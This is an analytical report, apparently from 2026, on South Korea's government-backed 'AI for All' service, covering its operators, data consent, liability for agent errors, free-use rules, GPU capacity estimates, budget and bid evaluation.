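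There is some evidence of demand for both parts. Financial News commissioned a survey asking 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 which functions they would like to use. Searching for information and getting answers came first, with 68.5 percent. Guidance on government support and public services, along with help applying for them, came second, with 38.6 percent. The survey left out people over 59, who may have more trouble with online forms.

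The two parts also make up for each other's weaknesses. Most people apply for a grant once or twice a year at most, too rarely to get used to an app that does nothing else. They may use a chatbot every day, but they already have good ones to choose from. A service that offers both gives them a reason to come back and to choose it over ChatGPT.

However, the agent's advantage over foreign chatbots comes mainly from its access to government systems and only partly from the operator's skill. A foreign chatbot cannot file the rent application because no Korean public office has given it a way to do so. If the government opened the same links to any service that met its security standards, the tenant could apply through ChatGPT, and access to public services would widen at least as much. But this would not help Korean models and might send official records through a foreign company's computers,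 which is probably the best reason to limit the links to Korean operators at first.

### What this costs a specialist

Companies that make popular chatbots may know nothing about welfare rules or the software that public offices use, while companies that build government systems may have no consumer product. To submit a complete bid, either kind of company had to find partners or learn the other's business in four weeks.

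ESTsoft, an AI service company that wanted to lead a consortium, kept the service platform for itself and brought in partners specializing in infrastructure, AI models, reliability, stability, search, public services and documents. The winners also lead consortiums, but they started with advantages that a small company cannot easily acquire through partnerships. SK Telecom and KT are two of Korea's largest telephone companies, and Kakao owns the country's most popular messaging app.

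The rules made partnerships fairly easy. Kim Myeong-seon of NIPA said there was no limit on which public bodies or other client organisations could take part. Lee Myeon-seong's task force at NIPA was still considering whether a company could join several consortiums, but he thought it could if it offered each one a different service. A company specialising in welfare applications might therefore work for more than one bidder. It would still depend on a larger company to reach the public, and it could lose its chance if the chatbot in the same bid was poor.

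The ministry could have held two contests, one for chatbots and one for a single public-service agent that every chatbot could use. A public-sector specialist could then have won the second on its own merits, and one team would have kept the rent grant's rules up to date, instead of three consortiums each doing so separately. The argument for three agents is that users can leave a bad one, and that a single supplier would face no competition after the award.

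Specialist companies may get another chance to take part later. Kim and Han report that the government wants an open platform where Korean companies can develop agents from public data and connect them to the services, and that it plans to help pay for development from 2027. Kakao also intends to open a marketplace for agents. In both cases, a company could offer an agent for housing benefits, for example, without having its own chatbot.

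### A separate service

Lee said in July that an operator can offer AI for All as an app, a website or in another form, but must launch it as a separate service. The operator may connect that service to its existing products, but may not simply add a few functions to an existing platform.

Kakao would break the rule if it added a button for grant applications to a chatbot that KakaoTalk users already have. It would comply if it launched a distinct AI for All service that people could open from KakaoTalk, even if most users never saw it anywhere else. The ministry chose Kakao's actual plan, in which people reach the service through KakaoTalk and telephone calls. So the rule seems to require a distinct service but let operators decide where people find it.

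KT's planned service, Ieum, combines a general agent with specialised services in about ten fields. A feature called Ieum Inside is meant to connect it with partners including the portal Daum, the fashion retailer Musinsa, the property platform Zigbang, the educational broadcaster EBS and BC Card.

The rule means people have to get to know a new service when they could have found the same functions in one they already use. But one practical benefit is that the ministry can count a separate service's users and check its use of Korean models more easily than if the functions were scattered across a large platform.

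Another risk is that the agents will work well only with companies in the same consortium. Experts raised this with Financial News, noting that shopping and financial sites abroad have been blocking AI agents. A KT user could then buy a coat from Musinsa by talking to Ieum, but might have to use another shop's website themselves. The government can decide how agents connect to its own offices, but the operators will have to negotiate with private companies.

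### Who holds the data, and on what consent

As Lee told the bidders, the operators hold users' data and are responsible for it, under close government monitoring. The operators can use the data to improve their services if the user consents, or after removing or disguising the personal information.

Removing names and telephone numbers may not be enough to make a conversation anonymous. If the tenant mentioned being a 26-year-old nurse who moved from a particular small island to Daejeon in March, someone who knows the island could probably work out who it is. Operators that improve their services with data from people who have not consented therefore also need to remove such combinations of details.

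Consent to the use of personal data to improve the service also differs from permission to use it to apply for a grant. The tenant may be happy for the agent to look up their income for the application, but not for the operator to keep that figure and train a model on it. In the answer, Lee does not distinguish between ordinary conversations and official records. Excluding official records from service improvement altogether would be safer, since people have little choice about what the state knows about them.

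Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the Personal Information Protection Commission, said in September that privacy protection for AI agents must not end once a person has consented. She said organisations should keep checking that an agent carries out its tasks and uses its powers properly, and be able to prove it. Financial News takes this to mean that people should be able to see what they have allowed an agent to do and what information it has used. This matters most for advance notifications, because a tenant who lets the agent watch for suitable grants in December might have long forgotten by June, when it could still be checking their income. A record the tenant can open, with the date and purpose of every check, would make it easier to notice this and withdraw permission.

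People have some reason to worry about leaks. BizHankook's *Enemy of Public AI* mentions that "Everyone's Startup", another ministry's project, recently leaked participants' personal information and business ideas. That leak reveals little about how well the three operators protect their systems, but an agent that deals with benefits would hold more sensitive information, including income and perhaps health. The science ministry is relying on supervision to address the risk. *'AI for Everyone' to Launch This Year* (Han, 2026) reports that the ministry presented plans for data protection and security in September, with the security checks still to come. In early December the operators were putting their services through a final review. The interior ministry also plans ethics standards and impact assessments for public AI, though these may not cover services that private companies run.

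The government is also considering vouchers and a "data dividend" to encourage competition and attract users, according to Edaily's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). A data dividend usually means paying people for the use of their data. If that is the plan, users would be paid for their consent, but people with little money would find it harder to refuse.

### Who answers for mistakes

Liability for wrong answers is less clear than liability for leaks. Asked about both, Lee replied that the operators are responsible for storing and managing data. The reply could also cover errors, but in November experts were still calling for a decision on whether the operator or the public office is responsible for wrong information or an application the user did not intend. They also wanted people to know where to complain and how to get compensation.

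Suppose the agent enters the wrong income and the tenant receives the rent grant for six months without being eligible. The office may demand 1.2 million won back. The tenant blames the operator, and the operator replies that the tenant approved the form. If the office's data was out of date, the operator can blame the office. Without a rule agreed beforehand, the tenant might have to repay the money before disputing who was at fault.

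The opposite mistake, wrongly concluding that the tenant does not qualify, is harder to notice. The tenant loses 200,000 won a month and may never find out. Asked about quality, Lee replied that people will not use a service that performs badly. That reply is weaker here than for a chatbot that writes clumsy emails, because people who never hear about a grant have no reason to leave. The ministry could look for such mistakes by testing the agents with invented applicants whose correct results it already knows.

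Small error rates add up over several steps. If an agent gets each of the five steps right 97 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 86 percent of applications will be free of errors. With 99 percent at each step, the figure rises to 95 percent, which would still leave some 49,000 flawed applications in a million. If the agent showed users the completed form before filing it, they would catch some of these errors, especially wrong names and addresses. They would be less likely to notice that the agent had misunderstood an eligibility rule, because they probably do not know the rule either.

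Korea's AI Basic Act offers some protection. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI and label what it produces. They must also manage risks, explain results and provide human supervision for high-impact AI. These stricter duties could well cover an agent that decided who receives a grant, but they might not cover one that only helps people apply, because an official or another system still makes the decision.

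The people who could benefit most from the agent may be the least able to check its work. In a government survey cited by Mahoning Matters, 31.9 percent of digitally vulnerable groups, such as older and low-income people, had used AI, compared with 59.4 percent of the general public. SK Telecom wants to reach these groups by phone call and text message. Someone who applies by phone call cannot see the form, so the agent would have to read the important answers aloud and get the caller's confirmation before submitting it.

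## What must be free and unlimited, and what may be charged for

Operators of AI for All must, in principle, provide the essential functions of the chatbot and the public-service agent free and without usage limits. They may earn money from specialised services and advanced functions, for example through advertising or paid options. This rule, which 안 reported from the July briefing for bidders, is much narrower than most descriptions of the program.

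### From the headlines to the rule

When the ministry chose the operators in August, TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026) included "no token limits" in its headline. The ministry's announcement of 13 July was almost as broad. In Koh's English account of it, the public would get the chatbot "without additional costs or usage limits", and Koh does not mention paid features.

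Eight days later, bidders heard that this applied to the essential functions. For those functions it is a principle (원칙), a word Korean officials often use for a rule that allows exceptions. 안 lists no exceptions. Accounts of the briefing differ slightly on how freely operators can charge for the rest. 안 writes that they can apply their own revenue models, while 김 of Newsway reports that business models for advanced functions have to be discussed first. Both would be true if the operator proposes a charge and the ministry has a say in it.

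### Which functions are essential

The chatbot's basic uses (everyday questions, search and writing) clearly count as essential. The published accounts of the rule do not mention long documents, image generation or deep reasoning.

Deep reasoning is the hardest feature to classify as free or paid. Deep reasoning and multimodal work are both expensive and, in the ministry's view, hard for Korean models, so both are natural candidates for the "advanced" label. But if operators charged for deep reasoning, the free service might be much like the free versions of foreign chatbots, which science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wants AI for All to beat.

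Cost is a bigger obstacle to handling long documents than model ability. If a page takes about 800 tokens, a 200-page report takes 160,000, which all four of the leading Korean models can handle. An operator could still treat handling anything over 20 pages as an advanced function.

The public-service agent's core tasks are finding a benefit, checking eligibility and applying, so these should be free wherever the operator offers them. Shopping and restaurant bookings look more like specialised services. Some functions fall in between, such as SK Telecom's planned AI that phones shops and public offices to check information for the user. A call to a district office about a housing benefit could reasonably count as a core task or a specialised service.

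The label "specialised" also doesn't make clear what an operator may charge for. According to 최 and 윤, NIPA plans to add specialised agents from 2027 for booking high-speed trains and explaining public benefits. Read literally, the July rule would let an operator charge for the benefits agent, although telling people about benefits is the main purpose of the free public-service agent. The ministry surely does not intend that, but a written list of essential functions would rule it out.

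### What "unlimited" leaves room for

The rule forbids limits on the amount of use (이용량). Speed limits, queues and smaller models affect something else, at least on paper.

Suppose a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. A user who never pauses can get 360 answers an hour, or 51 if the operator adds a one-minute queue before each answer. The queue would annoy someone who asks 20 questions a day, but they could still ask all 20. For a program sending questions around the clock, it would act as a usage limit, cutting the number of answers by about 86 percent.

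Operators have a fixed number of chips, so they can hardly avoid queues at busy times. It would be reasonable to allow a queue that everyone joins when the service is full, but to forbid one that starts after a user's hundredth question of the day, because that is effectively a usage limit.

The same test applies to the use of smaller models. Routing easy questions to them is clearly acceptable, because the ministry expected bidders to plan for it. Moving someone to a weaker model because they have asked too many questions is different, because it limits their use of the better one. The ministry does not appear to have publicly ruled on any of this.

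Blocks on automated use are easier to defend, because the ministry wants a chatbot for people. The state also intends to vary its subsidies with usage and user numbers, according to Financial News' *'AI for All' Government Subsidies to be Differentiatedly Distributed to 3 Companies* (2026), so without blocks it might end up subsidizing traffic from scripts.

### Four users

| User | What the rules settle | What they leave to the operator, perhaps with the ministry's agreement |
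|---|---|---|
| A pensioner asking about benefits | Free, with no limit on questions | Who pays for the phone call |
| A student summarising a 200-page PDF | Ordinary questions and writing are free | Whether long files are essential, and how many the student can upload |
| A programmer running an agent all day | Everyday questions are free | Whether coding agents are available at all, and at what price |
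| A business sending automated queries | No clear right to free use | Whether to block the queries, tolerate them or sell access |

The pensioner has the strongest claim but might still have to pay for calls. SK Telecom plans to let people call or text a designated number without installing an app. If the number is not toll-free, a pensioner whose phone plan charges by the minute would pay for the time spent listening to a long explanation, even though the service itself is free.

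The student can partly get around a limit on files by pasting the report into the chat in ten pieces, each of which counts as an ordinary question. But the model would summarise each piece separately, and could miss a contradiction between the second chapter and the ninth.

Free, unlimited use is difficult to offer programmers because of the volume. A coding agent that generates 50 tokens per second for eight hours produces 1.44 million tokens. A person who asks 20 questions a day and gets 500-token answers uses 10,000, so the agent uses as much output as 144 such people. An operator has good reason to call continuous coding an advanced function, and it would be hard to argue that it is an everyday question.

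The government promised free use to the public, so the promise probably doesn't cover businesses. But a shopkeeper who types in a question about a supplier's invoice is still a member of the public, and it would be odd to charge for that. Companies already sell automated access, and the permission to charge for specialised services seems wide enough to cover it.

### The free version of ChatGPT

The ministry justified the program partly by arguing that foreign services strictly limit their free versions. That argument weakened for text within a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that free ChatGPT users would get unlimited text chat from the following week, as 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 챗GPT 무료 '무제한' 선언…오픈AI, 구독 전략 다시 짠다* reported. ChatGPT is the most important comparison because it is by far the most popular AI app in Korea.

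OpenAI keeps the cost down by giving free users a lighter model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Free users also get a button that makes the model reason longer about complex questions. File uploads, images and other tools still have separate limits. Plus and Pro subscribers get a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a slider to control how much it reasons.

| Function | Free ChatGPT, as announced in August | AI for All, under the July rule |
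|---|---|---|
| Text chat | Unlimited, on a lighter model | Free and unlimited, with no published minimum for the model |
| Longer reasoning | Available through a button | Undecided |
| Files and images | Limited | Undecided |
| Applying for Korean public benefits | No link to government systems | Free in principle, where the agent can do it |

So the rules don't guarantee that the student with the PDF will get more from AI for All than from ChatGPT. Operators could offer more than the rules require, and competition may push them to. But the clearest advantage in the rules is the public-service agent, which depends on government offices opening their systems.

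The Korean rule should give users more protection than OpenAI's offer, which OpenAI can end at any time. An operator that limited ordinary chat would be breaking a condition of a government program.

### Where the operators' income could come from

None of the three operators appears to have announced advertising or a paid tier for AI for All by early December. According to 최 and 윤 in late November, the unsolved problems still included finding a business model that could keep the service free after state support ends.

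KT and Kakao could take commissions on sales made through their planned services, which would cost users nothing directly. KT is connecting its service, Ieum Cube, to the price comparison site Danawa and to its fashion and property partners. Kakao wants people to shop, book and pay without leaving the chat window. Commissions seem to be allowed, because advertising and paid options are only examples in 안's account of the rule.

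However, they would blur the line between essential and specialised. Suppose someone asks the free chatbot which laptop to buy, and the answer sends them to a partner that pays the operator for each sale. The answer is free, as it should be for an everyday question, but the user can't tell whether another shop was cheaper. Labelling paid recommendations would help, as would requiring the operator to include offers from companies that pay nothing.

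Advertising next to essential functions raises a similar problem. Operators may advertise in specialised and advanced functions, which suggests that they may not do so elsewhere. But an operator short of money might point out that an answer with an advertisement beside it is still free and unlimited. A tenant who asked about a rent grant could then see an advertisement for a loan.

Operators will probably face growing pressure to charge. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, wrote in July that the state would carry the early risk and step back once the market could sustain itself. Kim and Han report that the government will reduce its support as the services develop their own revenue models. Operators could then earn income from any function they can class as advanced, so the definition of "essential" will matter more in a few years than at launch.

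### The president's objection

At a cabinet meeting on 1 December, two weeks before the planned launch, President Lee Jae Myung said that it would be better to charge for the service so that people recognised its value, according to 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*. 최 expects the government to discuss returning at least the amount of the fee in local currency, which Korean local governments issue for spending in their own area.

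Lee also proposed a data dividend that would rise with use. According to 송, he reasoned that people should be paid for their contribution because the service gets smarter the more they use it. 김 of ZDNet Korea says the aim is to make Korean AI more competitive through public participation and competition between companies, without relying on a free service.

A fee would break the July rule even if it were fully refunded. People may well take more care over something they have paid for, and paying customers would give the operators a reason to improve. But users would have to register, pay and claim the refund before seeing any benefit, which would put off people who have never tried AI more than those who already subscribe to ChatGPT.

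A refund would also be expensive if the state paid for it. Han and Shin report a target of five million monthly users by the end of the year and a budget of 250 billion won for 2027. If the fee were a hypothetical 10,000 won a month, refunding five million people would use up that budget in five months. But the operators would receive the fees, so the government could cut its other support.

The dividend has a different weakness. If payments rose in proportion to output, the programmer's agent would earn as much as 144 ordinary users, and people would soon write scripts that only asked questions. The government would have to cap the payments or detect automated use, but a cap would give people much less reason to use the service more. The operators would also learn little from automated questions about what people need.

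Lee's remarks do not seem to have changed the launch terms. A day later, Telecompaper's *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services on 15 December* still described the program as providing free access.

### Who can use it

The government has promised the service to the whole population, but it does not appear to have published an age limit or a common login rule. Access will depend on each operator's entry requirements.

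Kakao's service, Toktok Baksa (roughly "Dr Toktok"), will run inside KakaoTalk, so the app's 49 million users will not have to install anything, according to 박 (2026), in *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동*. That number is close to the country's whole population. SK Telecom's A.dot All needs only a phone. KT will offer Ieum Cube on the web, in an app, through the portal Daum and on its television service, Genie TV.

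SK Telecom's planned link to Government24 is meant to cover 83 kinds of certificates and will use PASS, an identity verification service. Almost anyone will probably be able to chat, but only people who can prove their identity will be able to use the agent fully. Depending on how the operator checks identity, a foreign resident might get a free explanation of a benefit but be unable to request the certificate for it.

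Children are a harder case because, when a company relies on consent to process personal data, Korean privacy law requires a guardian's consent for anyone under 14. An operator can ask for a date of birth at sign-up, but if a ten-year-old calls the SK Telecom number from a grandparent's phone, the caller will appear to be the grandparent. KT will not know who is using a shared television unless each person signs in, and a family would not want one member's benefit applications to appear on it for everyone to see or hear.

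## Sizing the computing capacity and paying for it

The government is helping the operators with computing power in 2026 but does not plan to pay towards their running costs until 2027. At the July briefing, officials said that if the ministry chose two operators, each would get 256 of the 512 B200s. If it chose three, the one with the highest score would get 256 and the others 128 each. The ministry could still adjust these numbers based on the demand each company stated in its application and the evaluation results, 안 reported.

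In August it chose three operators and announced exactly this split, according to 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시 [상보]*. It did not publish the ranking, so outsiders do not know which of SK Telecom, Kakao and KT has the 256.

The operator with the best plan gets twice as many borrowed chips as each of the other two, but it may not attract the most users. All three have to serve the whole population without usage limits. Kakao will open its service inside an app with 49 million users, and may have to do so with 128 borrowed chips.

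### What the operators have to add

Nam reports that operators have to estimate their own user and query numbers and invest matching resources. The published accounts give no ratio, so "matching" could mean contributing as much as the state or covering whatever demand the borrowed chips can't meet. If an operator borrows 128 chips but estimates that it needs 600, it would add 128 under the first reading, leaving it 344 short, and 472 under the second. The second reading fits the promise of unlimited use better, because a shortage would make users queue.

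The rule gave bidders some reason to be honest about demand. A high forecast might have brought a company more chips but also implied a larger investment, while a low one was cheaper but would have looked weak to evaluators, who were also judging how each company planned to attract users. Even honest bidders were largely guessing, though, because nobody had run such a service in Korea before.

Large companies can meet this condition more easily than small ones. SK Telecom pointed to its own AI data centres when it applied. VESSL AI, a cloud company whose Korean unit belongs to KT's consortium, had secured more than 1,000 B200s by early August, according to *베슬AI, 엔비디아 B200 GPU 1천장 이상 확보…"AI 팩토리 확장"* (한, 2026). That is about twice as many as the government is lending to all three operators, but VESSL AI has not said it will use them for AI for All.

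### How many people 256 chips can serve

Four days after the call opened, Nam published an estimate of how many people the loaned chips could serve at once. Nam started from Nvidia's figure of 10,000 output tokens per second for one B200 running Llama 3.3. At that speed, 256 chips would generate 2.56 million tokens per second, enough for about 51,000 people at 50 tokens per second each.

The number of daily users can be far higher, because people use a chatbot for only a few moments a day. Nam assumes four questions per user, with answers of 500 tokens, or 2,000 tokens a day. Spread evenly over the 86,400 seconds in a day, this comes to about 0.023 tokens per second. But people ask more questions in the evening than at four in the morning, so Nam assumes that demand at the busiest time is six times the average, or 0.139 tokens per second per user. Dividing 2.56 million by 0.139 gives about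 18.4 million daily users. As a formula:

daily users = chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400 ÷ (tokens per user per day × peak factor)

The table varies the assumptions but keeps the peak factor at six.

| Case | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per user per day | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam's estimate | 256 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 18.4 million |
| Operator with the smaller share | 128 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 9.2 million |
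| All three operators together | 512 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 36.9 million |
| Long answers with hidden reasoning | 256 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4.6 million |
| Agent work | 256 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1.8 million |
| Agent work, smaller share | 128 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.9 million |
| Model that runs at a fifth of the speed | 256 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3.7 million |
| Agent work on the slower model | 256 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.4 million |

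With short answers, the three operators together could serve more people than the 23 million who use generative AI in Korea. Nam thought 256 chips might be enough at first, because most of these people already rely on foreign services and might use the Korean one only as a supplement. But that number would be enough only if the operators use light, well-optimised models, the number of users does not rise suddenly, and questions stay short and simple.

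The calculation also leaves out the text the model has to process. Chips process input much faster than they generate output, since they can handle the words of a question together but have to produce the answer one token at a time. Still, a 200-page report takes up computing time before the first word of the summary appears. Long conversations also fill the chip's memory, so fewer people can use the chip at once. Nam raises this as a cost problem for a service aimed at people unfamiliar with AI. Someone who does not know the name of a benefit may need ten exchanges to find it.

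### Agents and heavy users

An agent can use ten times as many tokens as a chatbot because it generates text at every step of an application, although the user sees only a few lines. If such work brought average use to 20,000 tokens per person a day, an operator with 256 chips could serve about 1.8 million people. The ministry wants everyone to have a personal agent, so this case is more relevant to its 2027 plans than Nam's four short answers.

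Nam also expects free, unlimited access to attract heavy users who now pay for other services. If just one user in a thousand ran a coding agent that generates 1.44 million tokens a day, and everyone else used 2,000, average daily use would rise to about 3,440 tokens. The number of users that 256 chips could serve would then fall from 18.4 million to 10.7 million.

### Large models on the same chips

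Nam warns that one chip could serve far fewer people if it runs one of the Korean models with more than 500 billion parameters. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 500 billion, and the newer A.X K2 has 688 billion. The capacity a model needs depends on its number of active parameters as well as the total.

The number of active parameters largely determines how much a chip has to calculate, since a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. Llama 3.3 uses all of its 70 billion parameters for each token, while A.X K2 uses only 33 billion. Counting only these operations, a B200 could generate about twice as many tokens with A.X K2 as with Llama 3.3. If A.X K2 used all its parameters for each token, the chip would generate only about a tenth as many as with Llama 3.3.

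The total number of parameters matters because the chips must keep all of them in memory, even those the current token does not need. A B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, Llama 3.3 takes up 70 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room for users' conversations. A.X K2 takes up 688 gigabytes, which would almost fill four chips, so an operator would spread it over more. Those chips have to exchange data for every token, and each may have to wait for the others. Operators can save space by storing the parameters less precisely, but the answers get worse if they go too far.

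A mixture-of-experts model like A.X K2 also needs a lot of traffic to run efficiently. Reading parameters from memory takes time, so a chip is more efficient when it reads each one once and uses it for many people's tokens. Different tokens need different parts of the model, so when few people are online, the chip may read a large part of the model to process a few tokens. The operators do not appear to have published measured speeds for their models, so it is hard to say whether Nam's 10,000 tokens per second is too high or too low.

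Using small models is the obvious way to save chips. SK Telecom has one with 7 billion parameters, which needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of Llama 3.3. If a router sends 80 percent of questions to a small model that takes a tenth of the chip time per question, and the answers are equally long, total chip time falls to 28 percent of what the large model alone would need. The same chips can then serve about 3.6 times as many people.

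But Nam also has doubts about using small models to connect public services, so operators will struggle to maintain quality while keeping the service free and unlimited. Routing helps only to the extent that the router can identify hard questions. For example, "Can I get help with my rent?" looks easy, but the right answer may depend on the tenant's age, income, household and city.

### The officials' reply

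Lee Jong-geun thought 512 chips would be more or less enough because building services on finished models takes fewer GPUs than developing models. The ministry had also discussed the number with companies beforehand.

This is a good answer for the development phase, but it doesn't show whether the service would have enough computing capacity for its users. A developer trains a model once, while the cost of running a service grows with every question. An operator might need few chips for a closed beta in October and thousands a year later. The difference hardly matters for 2026, because a launch on 15 December would leave only 17 days of public use that year. Lee acknowledged that the GPU support for running the service in 2027 might differ in scale.

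Industry doubts were mainly about that later period. An official at an AI service company told Nam that the timetable looked feasible because companies were already building chatbots on their own models. But it remained unclear who would cover the token costs and how the service would support itself financially.

### Using the chips in quiet hours

If peak demand is six times the average, a service with just enough capacity for the peak uses only a sixth of that capacity over the whole day. For an operator with 256 chips, that is equivalent to leaving about 213 idle.

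Asked whether operators could use the chips during quiet hours to train models or improve the service, Lee said the ministry should allow some use beyond inference (running a finished model to answer users) to develop and improve the service. He said the ministry would set the exact limits later, but it does not appear to have published them by early December.

Adjusting a model so that it fills in benefit forms more reliably should be acceptable, because users of AI for All gain from it. Using the chips overnight to train the next A.X model would be harder to justify. SK Telecom could sell that model to other customers, so the loan would partly subsidise a different business and put rival developers at a disadvantage. Many cases will fall in between, since an operator that improves its own model for the free service can usually use the improved version elsewhere. A simple safeguard would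 be to have operators report how many chip hours they use for training and for what purpose.

### Where Korean chips could come in

The quota for domestic models does not apply to hardware, and the government is lending American chips to run the Korean models. Kim Myeong-seon of NIPA said that although the call mentions only GPUs, a bid could earn extra points for contributing to the AI ecosystem if its consortium includes a Korean AI chip maker, especially as many of these companies are startups.

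Two of the winning consortiums include a chip maker. FuriosaAI belongs to Kakao's and Rebellions to KT's, according to member lists published in August. SK Telecom's listed partners do not include a chip maker, but they do include Nota, which compresses models so that they need less computing power.

Operators could most easily add Korean chips through their own investment. FuriosaAI and Rebellions design chips for inference, so an operator could keep its largest model on the B200s and run a small one for easy questions on Korean hardware. Developers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips, so the operator's engineers would first have to adapt its software and then check that the answers were just as good. With a launch due in December, they had little time to do this in the first year.

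### The money for 2027

The government's budget proposal of 1 September set aside 250 billion won for AI for All in 2027, including the cost of renting GPUs. Gong Jin-ho of the ministry said this would pay for about 2,000 B200s, enough for about 10 million daily users, and called the budget sufficient (서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*).

Gong's figures imply 5,000 daily users per chip, while Nam estimates 72,000. 서 does not report how the ministry made its calculation. With Nam's other assumptions unchanged, the formula could produce the ministry's ratio if each user generated 28,800 tokens a day instead of 2,000, or if each chip managed only about 700 tokens per second instead of 10,000. A combination is more likely, such as three times as much use on chips that run nearly five times slower. The ministry may also be keeping some chips in reserve. Its ratio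 is probably safer for planning because it leaves room for agents and large models.

At 5,000 users per chip, the 512 chips on loan in 2026 would serve about 2.6 million people a day, and an operator with 128 chips would serve 640,000. The government wants five million monthly users by the end of the year. If half of them came on the same day, they would use almost all of this capacity, and some operators would run out unless users were spread roughly in proportion to each operator's chips. With 128 chips, Kakao could serve 1.3 percent of KakaoTalk's users a day. If the launch is popular, the operators will depend on their own chips at least until the 2027 support arrives.

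The planned spending comes to 25,000 won a year per daily user, or about 2,100 won a month, which is not much for a service meant to come close to paid foreign ones. If all 23 million people who use generative AI in Korea came every day, the operators would need 4,600 chips at the ministry's ratio, and the annual cost would rise to 575 billion won. An ordinary company could then tighten its free limits, but the operators have to keep the essential functions unlimited.

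The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026) mentions AI for All among the plans the budget funds but gives no separate amount. According to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026), the ministry's AI budget stayed at the 9.4 trillion won proposed in September. The 250 billion won for AI for All therefore probably stayed in the budget, though neither article confirms it.

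The September proposal put the money for AI for All in the participatory budget, through which members of the public suggest and help choose projects. 손 (2026) reported in *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억* that AI for All made up 250 billion of that budget's 301 billion won. The government chose the 21 projects partly through a preference vote by a panel of about 600 citizens. The vote suggests the idea is popular, but the panel could hardly judge whether 2,000 chips would be enough.

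Far more money is going into developing models. The September proposal included 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, more than 15 times the budget for AI for All. These figures fit Lee's point that model development takes more computing power. They also suggest that the state could afford to give the free service more.

### Support after 2027

The government plans to support the infrastructure for five years, according to 김's summary of the July briefing in Newsway. But the National Assembly votes on the budget every year, so operators cannot count on a fixed sum, which makes the matching investment riskier. A company that buys chips needs several years to earn back their cost, and after 2027 it may have to rely on less public money and any income from paid functions. Renting chips would be more flexible, though often more expensive over the whole period.

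Ko Byoung-chul, a professor of computer engineering at Keimyung University, told ZDNet Korea that the government could take business away from private companies if it developed public chatbots or other AI services for the public itself. Ko would prefer public bodies to buy commercial Korean services, which would give startups a sales record to show new customers.

AI for All partly meets this objection, since private companies build and run the services. But a startup that charges 10,000 won a month for a writing assistant would still have to compete with a free one that the state helps pay for. Ko also wants the government to publish its GPU distribution criteria early and to reserve some GPUs for small companies and university laboratories. Under AI for All, a small company can benefit from the borrowed GPUs only if it is in one of the three consortiums, and even then it presumably depends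 on SK Telecom, Kakao or KT for its share.

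## Applying, being scored and being chosen

Companies had about five weeks to prepare a bid for AI for All. The call of 13 July set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 11 August, and officials explained the rules at the briefing on 21 July. A week before the deadline, the ministry and NIPA moved it to 18 August but still planned to launch by the end of the year, 김 of ZDNet Korea reported. Kakao, Naver and the three mobile carriers (SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus) were still studying the terms at that point.

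Once the bids were in, the ministry checked that each applicant was eligible. Evaluators then reviewed the written bids and heard presentations. The last steps were a review of the project budgets and the signing of agreements, which the ministry planned for early September at the time of the briefing 안 covered, but by late August planned only for some time in September. The budget review presumably dealt mostly with the companies' own spending, because the ministry had no money for the program in 2026, according to an official in Money Today's *[Exclusive] 'AI for All'* (2026).

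### Who could apply

A company could bid alone or lead a consortium, and it did not need its own model. Lee Myeon-seong of NIPA was inclined to let a company join several bids, but he could not yet say what would happen if two of them won. He said NIPA would discuss that case internally and tell bidders separately.

No company appears in more than one consortium in the member lists that The Asia Business Daily published after the deadline in *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao*. The Shinhan financial group came closest, with Shinhan Bank in Kakao's consortium and Shinhan Card in SK Telecom's.

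Small companies had more reason to care about this question than large ones. A startup that makes tax-return software, for example, could have improved its chances by joining two bids, but the lead companies might not have wanted a partner who knew a rival's plans. Without a firm rule, it was safer to join only one.

### How the evaluators scored the bids

The weights come from 서, 안 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] '모두의 AI' 5개사 서류평가 통과…SKT·KT·카카오·이스트소프트·제논*.

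| Review | What the evaluators scored | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Competitiveness of the AI models and the service | 40 |
| Written | Use of GPUs and plan for running the infrastructure | 30 |
| Written | Plan for developing the service | 30 |
| Presentation | Convenience, and the strategy for winning and keeping users | 50 |
| Presentation | Quality and stability of the service | 30 |
| Presentation | Contribution to the AI ecosystem | 20 |
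| Presentation | Bonus for the scale of "company matching" | Up to 3 |

The ministry had shown bidders the presentation criteria at the July briefing, where 박 photographed them, so companies knew four weeks before the deadline that half the points in the final round would depend on convenience and users.

Sources disagree on the second presentation criterion. 서 and colleagues write 안정성 (stability), while 안, reporting the ministry's announcement of the winners, writes 안전성 (safety), which differs by one letter. Financial News' *[Breaking] SK Telecom, Kakao, and KT Selected for 'Everyone's AI' Project* (2026) also has "safety", so that is probably the right word. A bidder could be good at one and poor at the other, since a stable service stays online when millions of people use it at once, whereas a safe one avoids harmful answers and protects personal data.

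The bonus is also ambiguous, because "matching" could mean two things. In Korean support programmes it usually means the resources a company adds to the state's, and operators of AI for All must invest alongside the government. But at the briefing, Kim Myeong-seon of NIPA used the word to mean teaming up with client organisations. If the usual meaning applies, a rich company could gain up to three points by promising to spend more.

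It is also not quite clear whether points from the written review counted towards the final ranking. A ministry official told 서 and colleagues that the evaluators had judged each bid suitable or unsuitable, mainly on technical grounds. It therefore seems that the written review was pass or fail, and that the presentation alone would decide the ranking.

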